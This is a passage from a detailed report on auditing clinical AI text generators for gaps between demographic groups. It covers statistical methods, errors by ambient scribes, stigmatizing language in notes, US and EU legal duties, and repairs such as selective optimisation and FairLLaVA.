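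A significant gap between women and men in only one racial group does not establish an interaction, though researchers commonly infer one after testing each group separately. Suppose that, with 150 reports in each of four groups, women score 0.10 below men among Black patients and 0.04 below among White patients. The standard error of each gap is 0.046, so only the gap among Black patients is significant. But the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.065, so it is easily compatible with zero.

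### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight groups allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If the groups do not truly differ and the auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% level, there is about an even chance that at least one result will be significant.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 28 = 0.0018, the next with 0.05 ÷ 27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The auditor can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. This is less strict and suits a search for groups to investigate further, but a public statement that a model disadvantages a particular group needs the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

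Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. With 150 reports in each group, an uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 between two groups. At the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold, the gap has to be 0.18 for the same chance of detection. Planning fewer comparisons is therefore better than running all of them and correcting afterwards.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every attribute. For instance, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This needs eight tests for eight groups, but it can miss the gaps an intersectional audit is meant to find. In the earlier example of gaps that cancel out, it would compare White men with Black women (both 90% correct) and White women with Black men (both 80%), and find no difference. Comparing each group with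 all other patients also takes one test per group, and it would find these gaps if the groups were large enough.

The auditor also has to count unplanned comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. A correction for Chen and colleagues' 18 comparisons would be too weak if they picked those 18 from a larger set. Researchers can instead use half the patients to find groups whose results suggest bias and the other half to test them, though halving the data weakens the tests of small groups most.

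Which group is worst served can be as uncertain as the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer models, cites research showing that conclusions about fairness can change when researchers resample the data, and that uncertainty can reverse fairness rankings. A bootstrap can show how often each group comes last. If Black men come last in 40% of the samples and White women in 35%, the audit should not name either group as worst served.

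### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in false negative rates across the diabetes groups, but the confidence intervals were very wide. They concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model performed equally well for everyone. The UniRG-CXR developers interpreted their own non-significant gaps as evidence of equal performance.

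To show that two groups are close enough, the auditor needs an equivalence test like the one in the pain audit, with a limit set in advance. If the limit is 0.05 in either direction, there are four possible conclusions:

| Confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.03 | Equivalent within the limit |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | A real gap, but within the limit |
| 0.07 to 0.15 | A gap larger than the limit |
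| −0.03 to 0.12 | Inconclusive |

The standard equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. A 95% interval is stricter.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. For two groups of 150 reports with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 90% interval extends 0.076 on either side of the observed gap. Even if the two observed averages were identical, the audit could not establish equivalence within 0.05. It would need about 1,100 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so when there is no true gap. The pain audit could show equivalence for its pain ratings partly because it used the same cases for every identity, which removes most of the variation between patients.

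To claim that a model serves all groups equally well, an auditor must show equivalence for every pair of groups. The auditor does not have to correct for the number of pairs, because the claim fails if any pair fails the test. But the outcome will usually depend on the smallest group, so an audit of many groups will often be inconclusive.

### Dropping and merging small groups

Many auditors leave out a group of six patients or combine it with others. Dropping every group with fewer than 25 patients would remove nearly half of the 32 diabetes groups but less than 5% of the patients. The remaining table would look much steadier because it would no longer include the people we know least about. They are often the people the audit was meant to protect. Lum and colleagues also warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

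Merging small groups keeps their patients in the table but can hide how badly some of them fare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports average 0.80 for 60 Asian patients, 0.60 for 20 Native American patients and 0.75 for everyone else. If the auditor combines the first two groups as "Other", their average is also 0.75, so neither difference shows. The merged category is also hard to act on, since no community or clinic corresponds to it.

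An auditor who must merge categories should combine those that matter least to the question. For example, an audit of race and sex can use two age bands instead of four and keep the racial categories unchanged. Pooling several years of reports, or data from several hospitals, can enlarge a group without merging it with another, as long as the model and scoring method stayed the same.

Six reports are too few for a reliable average, but a radiologist can check them all against the images in an afternoon. If two of them miss a collapsed lung, the hospital should investigate, even if the result is not statistically significant. An identity-swap test can add evidence about how the model responds to the group's stated identity, but not about the illnesses or images of actual patients in the group.

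### A reporting checklist

An audit report should give:

- the groups, quality measures, main comparisons and largest acceptable gap that the auditor chose before seeing the results, with any later additions labelled as exploratory
- the number of patients and reports in every intersectional group, and the number of patients with missing attributes
- the average score and 95% confidence interval for every group, including the small ones, alongside the single-attribute results
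- the gap between the best and worst groups, next to the gap that shuffled data would produce
- the variance between groups after subtracting sampling variance, with a double-corrected interval if it comes from a bootstrap
- each interaction that the audit tested, with its confidence interval and the smallest interaction the audit could have detected
- the total number of comparisons, the method of correction, and the p-values before and after it
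- a verdict on each main comparison: equivalent, a gap within the limit, a gap beyond it, or inconclusive
- raw averages beside any that a model has adjusted
- every group that the auditor merged or left out, with its size and the reason

Where privacy rules forbid publishing the figures for a very small group, the report should still name the group and state that the hospital has the results.

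## Judging whether a gap matters to patients

An auditor who tests for equivalence must decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable. That limit depends on how many findings the text leaves out for each group and how many of those omissions affect someone's care, so statistics cannot supply it.

### From a score to missed findings

Suppose a fifth of patients have cardiomegaly, and generated reports state it for 80% of the affected patients in one group and 74% in another (invented figures). Of every 1,000 patients in each group, 200 have the condition. The reports leave it out for 40 of them in the first group and 52 in the second, so 12 more patients per 1,000 have it left out. In general:

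extra omissions per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × share with the finding × gap in recall

If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, the same six-point gap means 1.2 extra omissions per 1,000 patients. That is a tenth as many as for an enlarged heart, but a missed pneumothorax can kill, whereas the patient's doctor may have known about an enlarged heart for years. The auditor should therefore report the omissions for each finding separately instead of adding them up.

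The confidence interval needs converting too. If the recall figures came from 200 affected patients in each group, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 14 points, or from 4 fewer omissions per 1,000 to 28 more.

Running the calculation backwards is a good way to set the limit for an equivalence test. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have cardiomegaly, and a hospital's clinicians would accept at most 5 extra omissions of it per 1,000 patients, the largest acceptable gap in recall is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 percentage points.

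A model with equal recall for two groups will still omit a finding more often in the group where it is more common. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have cardiomegaly, a model with 80% recall for both omits it for 60 of every 1,000 older patients and 20 of every 1,000 younger ones. Its errors could therefore harm a larger share of older patients.

A gap in word overlap can't be converted in this way. A six-point gap in ROUGE-L could arise because one group's radiologists write "the heart is enlarged" where the model writes "cardiomegaly", a difference that does not harm the patients.

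### Between the draft and the patient

An omission in a draft does harm only if it survives review and changes what someone does. Suppose clinicians restore 75% of the missing mentions of cardiomegaly in both groups. Omissions per 1,000 fall from 40 to 10 in the first group and from 52 to 13 in the second, so the difference shrinks from 12 to 3. But if clinicians restore only 60% in the second group, about 21 omissions remain there, and the difference is still about 11. These two cases look the same in an audit of drafts alone.

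Clinicians often correct the summaries an ambient scribe produces. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, before and after the GPs started using a scribe. Most of the GPs said the summaries were not always accurate, so they had to check and adjust nearly every one. Even so, notes from the scribe period recorded about 20% fewer symptoms and 12% more signs (things the doctor observes) than the earlier notes. The two periods involved different patients, which could explain some of this.

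An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Doctors with very many patients can easily miss errors in transcripts and notes, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out. The same draft could therefore do more harm in a crowded clinic than in a quiet one, and some groups of patients are more likely to use crowded clinics.

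An omission can also reappear in later drafts, because the next radiologist may compare a new X-ray with the old report, and a model such as UniRG-CXR can take the earlier report as input. To trace this, an auditor can check whether the signed report, the discharge summary and the next report mention each finding that a draft omitted.

That would still be a study of text, and establishing harm requires finding out whether treatment came later or the patient got sicker. None of the fairness audits described so far followed patients' health, so they show only gaps in text.

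### Stigmatizing words in drafts and final notes

Clinicians' edits can add stigmatizing language as well as remove it. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied visit notes from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. It compared 66,297 sections that two commercial scribes had drafted with the versions clinicians signed, and searched both for 251 stigmatizing terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed 4,014 terms and added 7,253.

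The word list makes these percentages hard to interpret. "Control" accounts for 35% of the mentions of listed words in the drafts and "believes" for 17%, but a doctor who writes "blood pressure under good control" is not criticizing the patient. The list also includes "failure" and "non-alcoholic", which occur in the names of diseases such as heart failure. The true share of stigmatizing drafts is probably far below a fifth.

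The count of "control", however, fell from 6,935 to 6,404, so it does not explain the increase. About three-quarters of the net rise comes from two other words. "States" went from 360 mentions to 1,674, and "apparently" from at most 38 to 1,148. "The patient states" is a routine phrase, but "apparently" can suggest that the doctor doubts the patient. Clinicians also added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They probably made some notes more sceptical, though by less than the totals suggest.

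The study may also undercount removals. Zhou and colleagues left out 32,034 drafts, about a third of those they collected, because the matching final section was empty. If clinicians threw out a draft partly because of its wording, the study did not count that as a removal.

Zhou and colleagues did not compare patients by race, sex, age or insurance, so their results cannot show whether notes were worse for some groups than for others. That comparison would be worth making, because studies of manually written notes have found that patients from minority backgrounds are more likely to be described in stigmatizing terms, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation. If clinicians add "apparently" more often to notes about Black women, the final notes will have a gap that was not in the drafts.

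### Errors in three deployed scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations in August 2026 and added some notes from a June pilot. A language model searched the 565 notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors that seemed important. A panel of two models then rejected every one it defensibly could, which left 618. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

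Some of the errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Other notes described physical examinations in consultations that took place by telephone. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient.

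The error rate depends heavily on the standard of review. The same model upheld 79.0% of a sample of the proposed errors under a lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under a strict one. The share it upheld was four and a half times as high for one product as for another under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one. A gap between groups of patients could shrink or grow too, so an auditor should check whether it persists under both standards.

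Fox and colleagues break down their main results by product, source of the consultation and type of error, but not by patients' race, sex or age. The consultations were recordings and scripts, including UK recordings of real doctors seeing actors, and none involved real patients.

The scribes also had no access to patient records, and they often made up a name or sex instead of leaving it blank. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. A linked patient record should prevent many of these mistakes, but in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians using a deployed scribe also complained of misgendering and confused names. An auditor should therefore take each patient's sex from the hospital's records, not from the generated note.

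### Language, accent and race

Most published evaluations of scribes involve mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, according to *Beyond Time Saved*. A few recent studies give some idea of what happens to other patients.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five visits as patient, doctor and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Most were in the patient's words:

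| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in interpreting the doctor | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well, and an AI scribe recorded "no other hearing problems". But one scribe recovered two symptoms from the original Spanish that the interpreter had dropped. The study did not include human note-takers, and a doctor who speaks no Spanish might have copied as many of the mistakes. With only 20 errors, the percentages are very uncertain. Still, only patients who need an interpreter face this risk, so an audit of visits in English would miss it.

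The Dutch GPs also found that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. The researchers interviewed 48 patients and saw no differences by age, ethnicity or education, but the interviews covered patients' experiences, such as whether they felt comfortable with the scribe, and not the accuracy of the notes.

Evidence on race comes mainly from speech recognition. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found error rates twice as high for Black speakers. Current systems may do better. The study also counted wrong words in transcripts, and a scribe can get several words wrong without leaving a symptom out of the note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* cites a 2025 paper in which Koenecke and colleagues argue that such errors fall disproportionately on people with speech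 disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents.

None of these studies compares note quality between intersectional groups. An auditor could do this by having men and women with several different accents read the same patient's lines, then checking each note against the script.

### How one note can affect the next decision

Stigmatizing language matters most if it changes how the next reader treats the patient. That reader may be another model. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They wrote a neutral note for each condition, then reworded up to 21 passages to express doubt, blame or contempt. For example, they replaced "still has 10/10 pain" with a statement that the patient "is insisting" on that score. They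 did not change the vital signs or test results.

The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 (most limited care) to 100 (most comprehensive). All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single reworded passage produced a significant change, and more passages had a larger effect. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms lowered the treatment scores most.

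Some of the effect may come from missing information. One stigmatizing passage describes the patient as dependent on narcotics and often in the emergency department, but omits the neutral version's explanation that he has eight to ten pain crises a year. More intensive care is also not always better. Real notes probably contain little stigmatizing language, since the Irvine notes with any listed term typically had about one per 200 words. The two studies also differ in what they count as stigmatizing. One neutral passage says the patient "believes" he may have fibromyalgia, a word on the Irvine list.

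Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races, and these had much less effect than the wording. This fits the small differences in the pain audit. But a model that ignores identity can still pass on another writer's bias:

gap passed on = difference in how often the groups' notes contain the language × effect of the language

As an invented example, suppose a model expresses doubt in 10% of its notes about Black women and 4% of those about other patients, and that doubt in a note makes a second model 20 percentage points less likely to recommend stronger pain relief. Black women would then get that recommendation 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 points less often. An identity-swap test of the second model would miss this gap, because the test uses the same note for every patient.

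Human readers may react the same way, and Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors who read stigmatizing notes chose less aggressive treatment. However, their own experiment tested only models and invented patients, so although it shows that biased wording can change a recommendation, it doesn't show that any patient received worse care.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) bars healthcare providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which are any tools, automated or not, that they use to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national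 origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

A model that drafts an X-ray impression from the image and the patient's age and sex seems to fit this definition. Ambient scribes are less clear, because the definition does not mention documentation, although doctors use notes to make decisions. For generated advice in other languages, a separate rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation whenever accuracy is essential.

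The general prohibition in the same regulations covers discrimination on any of the listed grounds "or any combination thereof", which includes the kind of combined claim that the court refused to hear in *DeGraffenreid*. The provision on decision support tools lists the same grounds without that phrase. Neither provision requires a provider to compare text quality between groups, whether they are defined by one attribute or by a combination.

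Two recent changes affect enforcement. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rules' provisions on gender identity in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

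LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulations incorporate the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules, so an unintended racial gap in generated text may also become harder to act on. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so an audit could still matter in a legal case.

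Amendments that took effect in summer 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws listed in Annex I. Those products include medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. Whether a text generator counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so software that drafts diagnoses is more likely to qualify than a scribe that only records a conversation.

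Once the duties apply, Article 10 will require developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. Under Article 13, the system's instructions must state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the groups it is meant to serve. Neither article requires developers to report results for combinations of attributes, such as sex and age, so separate figures for women and for older patients might be enough. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes it easier to audit combined groups, because an auditor cannot compare racial groups without data on race.

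## Finding the cause of a gap and repairing it

An audit can show that older patients get worse reports without showing why, and the right repair depends on the cause. If the gap comes from how radiologists write the reference texts, retraining the model will not fix it. If the model infers patients' race from the images, adding more images may not help either.

### Reference length, findings and training cases

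Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of the gaps in their chest X-ray reports and found three correlations:

- Longer reference texts went with lower ROUGE scores (r = −0.21).
- More positive findings went with higher CheXpert scores (r = 0.26).
- Groups with more training cases had higher ROUGE scores (r = 0.26).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so reference length accounts for about 4% of the variation in ROUGE between reports. An auditor can also estimate how much of a gap between two groups a factor could explain:

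explained gap = r × (difference between the groups' averages on the factor ÷ standard deviation of the factor)

In Chen and colleagues' data, reference texts averaged 62.89 words for older patients and 60.23 for younger ones. If we assume that length has a standard deviation of 25 words, it explains a gap of 0.21 × 2.66 ÷ 25 = 0.02 standard deviations in the score. With 1,341 test cases, a gap has to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The age gap in ROUGE was significant, so length probably explains no more than a fifth of it. The number of positive findings also differed very little by age (5.13 against 5.01), although the kinds of findings could differ more.

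The number of training cases is the weakest explanation for the gap. White patients had 64,783 cases and Black patients 19,568, yet reports for Black patients scored higher on ROUGE. A correlation of 0.26 with the reported p-value of 0.02 implies about 80 data points, but two sexes, two age bands and two races give only 26 groups, even including those defined by just one or two of these attributes. The calculation therefore probably used the same groups several times.

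Chen and colleagues attribute older patients' lower ROUGE scores partly to a smaller number of training cases, but the inconsistent data table described earlier leaves this in doubt. If the table's counts are right and its percentages are wrong, older patients had more training cases and are another exception to the rule that groups with fewer cases score lower.

Bhosale and colleagues also found that group size did not predict performance. Besides MIMIC-CXR, they tested models on PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. Patients over 65 were by far the largest age group in PadChest, but none of the existing models wrote its best reports for them.

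### Identity in the images

A model can use a patient's race or sex even when the input doesn't state them. Bhosale and colleagues took a program trained on two other X-ray collections and tested it on MIMIC-CXR images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for identifying sex and 0.89 for race. Its age estimates were off by seven years on average.

This shows that the identity information is available, but not that report-writing models rely on it. Hospitals may also image different groups with different machines or in different positions, and either could affect report quality. An auditor can check for this by comparing groups within one machine type and one position. A more direct test is to remove the identity information from the model and see whether the gap shrinks, which is the idea behind FairLLaVA.

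### Language inherited from human notes

Models that learn from doctors' notes may also learn how doctors write about different patients. Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2026), in *See Me, Believe Me*, searched the records of 41,886 hospital patients for four kinds of words that could undermine a patient's account. They then modelled which patients were in the top tenth for each kind. Their coefficients imply these odds for adults, relative to White men:

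| Kind of word | Black or Latino men | White women | Black or Latina women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental ("claims") | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.93 |
| Stigmatizing ("faking") | 2.02 | 1.10 | 2.07 |
| Evidential ("complains") | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.26 |
| Negative ("combative") | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

The odds of judgmental and stigmatizing words differed greatly by race but very little by sex. Black and Latina women had about the same odds as Black and Latino men, so these two rows show no extra disadvantage for women.

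The racial gap may partly reflect differences in disease rates. The word lists include conditions that are more common in some minority groups, such as diabetes, so a group with more diabetes would seem to have more stigmatizing notes. The models were also about 90% accurate, the same accuracy as guessing that no patient was in the top tenth.

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested whether a model repeats the patterns in the notes it learned from. ClinicalBERT, released in 2019, does not write reports. It predicts a missing word in a sentence, such as "The Black female patient became ___". Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes, inserted eight combinations of race and sex, and compared the probability of certain words with their probability for a White man. The next step was to check whether each difference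 matched how often the word appeared in notes about each racial group. These are the six significant results for Black women:

| Word | Model's probability for Black women | Uses per 10,000 words, Black patients | Uses per 10,000 words, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused | Lower | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| requested | Lower | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| declined | Lower | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| agreed | Lower | 5.4 | 5.2 |
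| agitated | Lower | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| presented | Higher | 50.8 | 41.9 |

Five of the six contradict the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from the model and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

The evidence is too weak to support that. The published rates are consistent with a sample of only about 13,000 words on Black patients, in which "agitated" appears six times and "agreed" seven times. One fewer use of either word would remove the contradiction. The result for "refused" is firmer, with 20 uses compared with the 10 expected from the rate for White patients. But the rates combine men and women, so they do not show how doctors wrote about Black women. The main figure, 21 contradictions among 32 significant results, is also hard to check because the paper lists only 17 results.

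Soetan calls these contradictions "bias amplification", but a model that makes "refused" less likely for Black women is reversing the pattern in the notes. Soetan acknowledges that this may happen because the inserted descriptions are rare in real notes and the model is reacting to unusual phrasing. A stronger test would be to train one copy of a model on the original notes and another on notes with the suspect words edited out, then compare what the two copies write.

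### Preferences added after the initial training

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* suggests that this second stage, called post-training, may explain why several models gave White men unexpectedly low priority in emergency triage.

Most of the models in that study are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check this. With an open model, an auditor could run the same identity-swap test on the versions before and after post-training. If the preference appears only in the later version, adding more balanced clinical notes to the initial training would probably be the wrong repair.

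### Adding or reweighting cases

The simplest repair is to show the model more cases from the group with worse reports. Chen and colleagues tried this by increasing the number of men's cases to match the number of women's, and the gap remained. However, the training data already had 50,273 cases from men and 51,965 from women, so matching meant adding only about 3%. The test is therefore weak evidence of what oversampling could do for a group that is scarce in the data.

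Bhosale and colleagues tested larger changes on MIMIC-CXR, with LLaVA-Rad as the main comparison. Resampling the data so that every group appeared equally often nearly doubled the racial gap on the GREEN score, from 8.0 to 15.3 points. Giving more weight to rare groups' cases reduced that gap to 5.5 points but lowered the overall score from 35.8 to 24.4.

### Training on the hardest cases

Chen and colleagues' own repair is called selective optimisation. Training normally goes through small batches of cases and adjusts the model using every case in each batch, but selective optimisation uses only the hardest ones.

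First, the model calculates how improbable it finds each word of the reference text. This is the cross-entropy loss, and a higher value means a harder case:

L_CE = −Σ log p(word | input and previous words)

Word-by-word loss does not distinguish a missed diagnosis from a missed phrase, so the second step adds a test of medical judgment. Other models write several candidate reports for the same case, and the researchers rank them from best to worst by ROUGE and CheXpert scores. The model being trained then gives each candidate a score, and the ranking loss penalises it for putting them in the wrong order:

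L_rank = Σ max(0, Δᵢ − score(Cᵢ) + score(Cᵢ₊₁))

Here Cᵢ is the candidate in position i, and Δᵢ is the margin by which its score should exceed the next candidate's. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the model gives three candidates, listed from best to worst, scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.30. The first pair is in the wrong order and adds 0.1 − 0.60 + 0.65 = 0.15. The second pair is in the right order by more than the margin, so it adds nothing.

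Finally, the method adds the two losses and trains on only the cases with the highest totals:

selected cases = top γ of the batch by L_CE + L_rank

The rule contains no group label, although the article describes it as giving more emphasis to hard cases from underrepresented groups. A practical advantage is that a hospital could use the method without recording race, but it helps a group only if that group's cases are hard for the model. A case can also be hard because the radiologist's report is wrong, and the method would then emphasize learning the mistake.

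The average gap fell by 35%, while accuracy usually changed by less than 2%. Most differences between intersectional groups were no longer significant. Some groups that had scored lower on ROUGE also improved. In the report-writing task, men, older patients and White patients got higher scores on ROUGE and on CheXpert precision and F1.

The 35% is difficult to interpret because the article defines a gap in two ways. One is a formula that averages differences between individual cases, so the gap would shrink if all reports became more similar in quality, even if the groups' averages did not change. The researchers also highlighted the intersectional groups with the largest gaps before the repair, and extreme gaps tend to shrink when someone trains and tests again. Repeating the comparison on new patients, with groups chosen in advance, would address this second problem.

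### Removing identity from the model's internal state

FairLLaVA tries to stop the model from using identity at all. As a model processes an X-ray, it represents the image and text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Bhosale and colleagues add a small classifier that tries to guess the patient's race, age group and sex from those numbers. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier learns to guess better, while the report-writing model stays fixed.
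2. The report-writing model learns to write accurate reports and to make its hidden states less useful to the classifier, which now stays fixed.

The second step uses this penalty:

L_DIM = average of log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average of log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ)

φ is the probability that the classifier gives to patient i's true attribute, aᵢ. In the first average it sees that patient's own hidden state, hᵢ, and in the second it sees another patient's, hⱼ. Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9. The first average is log 0.9 = −0.11. With other patients' hidden states it is right only half the time, so the second average is −1.20, and the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess at 0.5 for everyone, the averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

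Training needs demographic labels, but the finished model does not. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR, in points out of 100:

| | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Race gap, RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Race gap, GREEN | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Race gap, GREEN, age and sex fixed | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Age gap, GREEN | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Sex gap, RadGraph-F1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Sex gap, GREEN | 2.3 | 1.8 |
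| Overall RadGraph-F1 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Overall GREEN | 35.8 | 34.3 |

Most gaps narrowed, especially those between age groups. The racial gap on GREEN widened overall but narrowed among patients of the same age group and sex. The test data included so few Hispanic and Asian patients that either change could be partly due to chance. The improvement on PadChest was slight, with the age gap on GREEN falling from 31.5 to 30.5 points.

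Bhosale and colleagues mainly report a combined measure, the equity-scaled score:

equity-scaled score = overall score ÷ (1 + gap)

An auditor should avoid this measure because its rankings depend on the units. For race on GREEN, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B gets 16.1 ÷ 2.9 = 5.6, which is higher than FairLLaVA's 34.3 ÷ 11.0 = 3.1. If the same scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the ranking reverses, with FairLLaVA at 0.31 and Qwen at 0.16.

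The paper also uses this measure to compare FairLLaVA with Chen and colleagues' method on CheXpert labels. FairLLaVA scores about 69 and Chen's method about 24. Each method's score is nearly the same for race, age and sex, which suggests that the gaps between groups hardly affect the score. The comparison therefore probably shows that FairLLaVA writes more accurate reports, not that it is fairer.

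### Prompts and step-by-step reasoning

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found prompting and debiasing algorithms promising, but called for validated methods before clinical use.

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case had eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. The researchers compared a basic prompt with instructions to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the answers, and with instructions to think step by step. With the basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons. This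 fell to four with repetition and none with step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The study suggests that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, but it made 288 comparisons without correcting for their number. About 14 would be significant by chance at the 5% level, and 14 were. The comparisons also overlap. Gemini's unusually high accuracy for Hispanic women with the basic prompt accounts for three of the ten differences. A proper test would check whether the effect of identity differs between prompts.

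The evidence from triage is weaker than it first appears. Lee and colleagues reran their identity-swap test on four models with step-by-step reasoning, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-priority groups shrank in all four. But the published averages are consistent only with samples of 42 to 65 of the 190 patients for direct answers and 118 to 171 for step-by-step answers. The last two columns below show what the gaps would be across all 190 patients if the missing ones had received the same triage level under every identity.

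| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, all 190 | Step by step, all 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On that assumption, reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini, made little difference to the Claude models and nearly doubled GPT-4o's gap. The assumption may be wrong, but the comparison is unreliable unless both sides include the same patients. In Lee and colleagues' own test across all 12 groups, GPT-4o's result also became significant when it reasoned, as the p-value fell from 0.52 to 0.01.

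Reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In a separate test on 1,000 emergency patients, GPT-4o's agreement with the nurses' triage levels (weighted kappa) fell from 0.56 to 0.39 with reasoning. It rated 35.7% of patients less urgent than the nurses did, up from 31.8%. Some of the nurses' levels may have been wrong, and agreement barely changed on a Korean data set that experts had reviewed. Reasoning also doesn't help with every task. When asked to invent teaching cases, reasoning models stereotyped by race at least as much as GPT-4 did.

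### Editing the notes

If biased wording comes from human notes, a hospital could edit the notes before a model or another doctor reads them. Andrews and colleagues tried this on excerpts from 24 patients' notes. They made two edited versions of each excerpt, one using fixed replacements (such as "expressed concerns of" for "complains of") and one using GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini often substituted words that were themselves on the researchers' list, such as "reports". It also changed facts. When editing a note about an unemployed woman who lived alone, it wrote that she "lives independently" and left out her unemployment, which a discharge planner would need to know about. The fixed rules also made mistakes, such as changing "She reports taking an unknown antibiotic" to "She has been taking an unknown antibiotic", which turns the patient's account into an established fact. Anyone using this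 repair should therefore check the edited notes for lost or altered information as well as for stigmatizing words.

### How repairs fail

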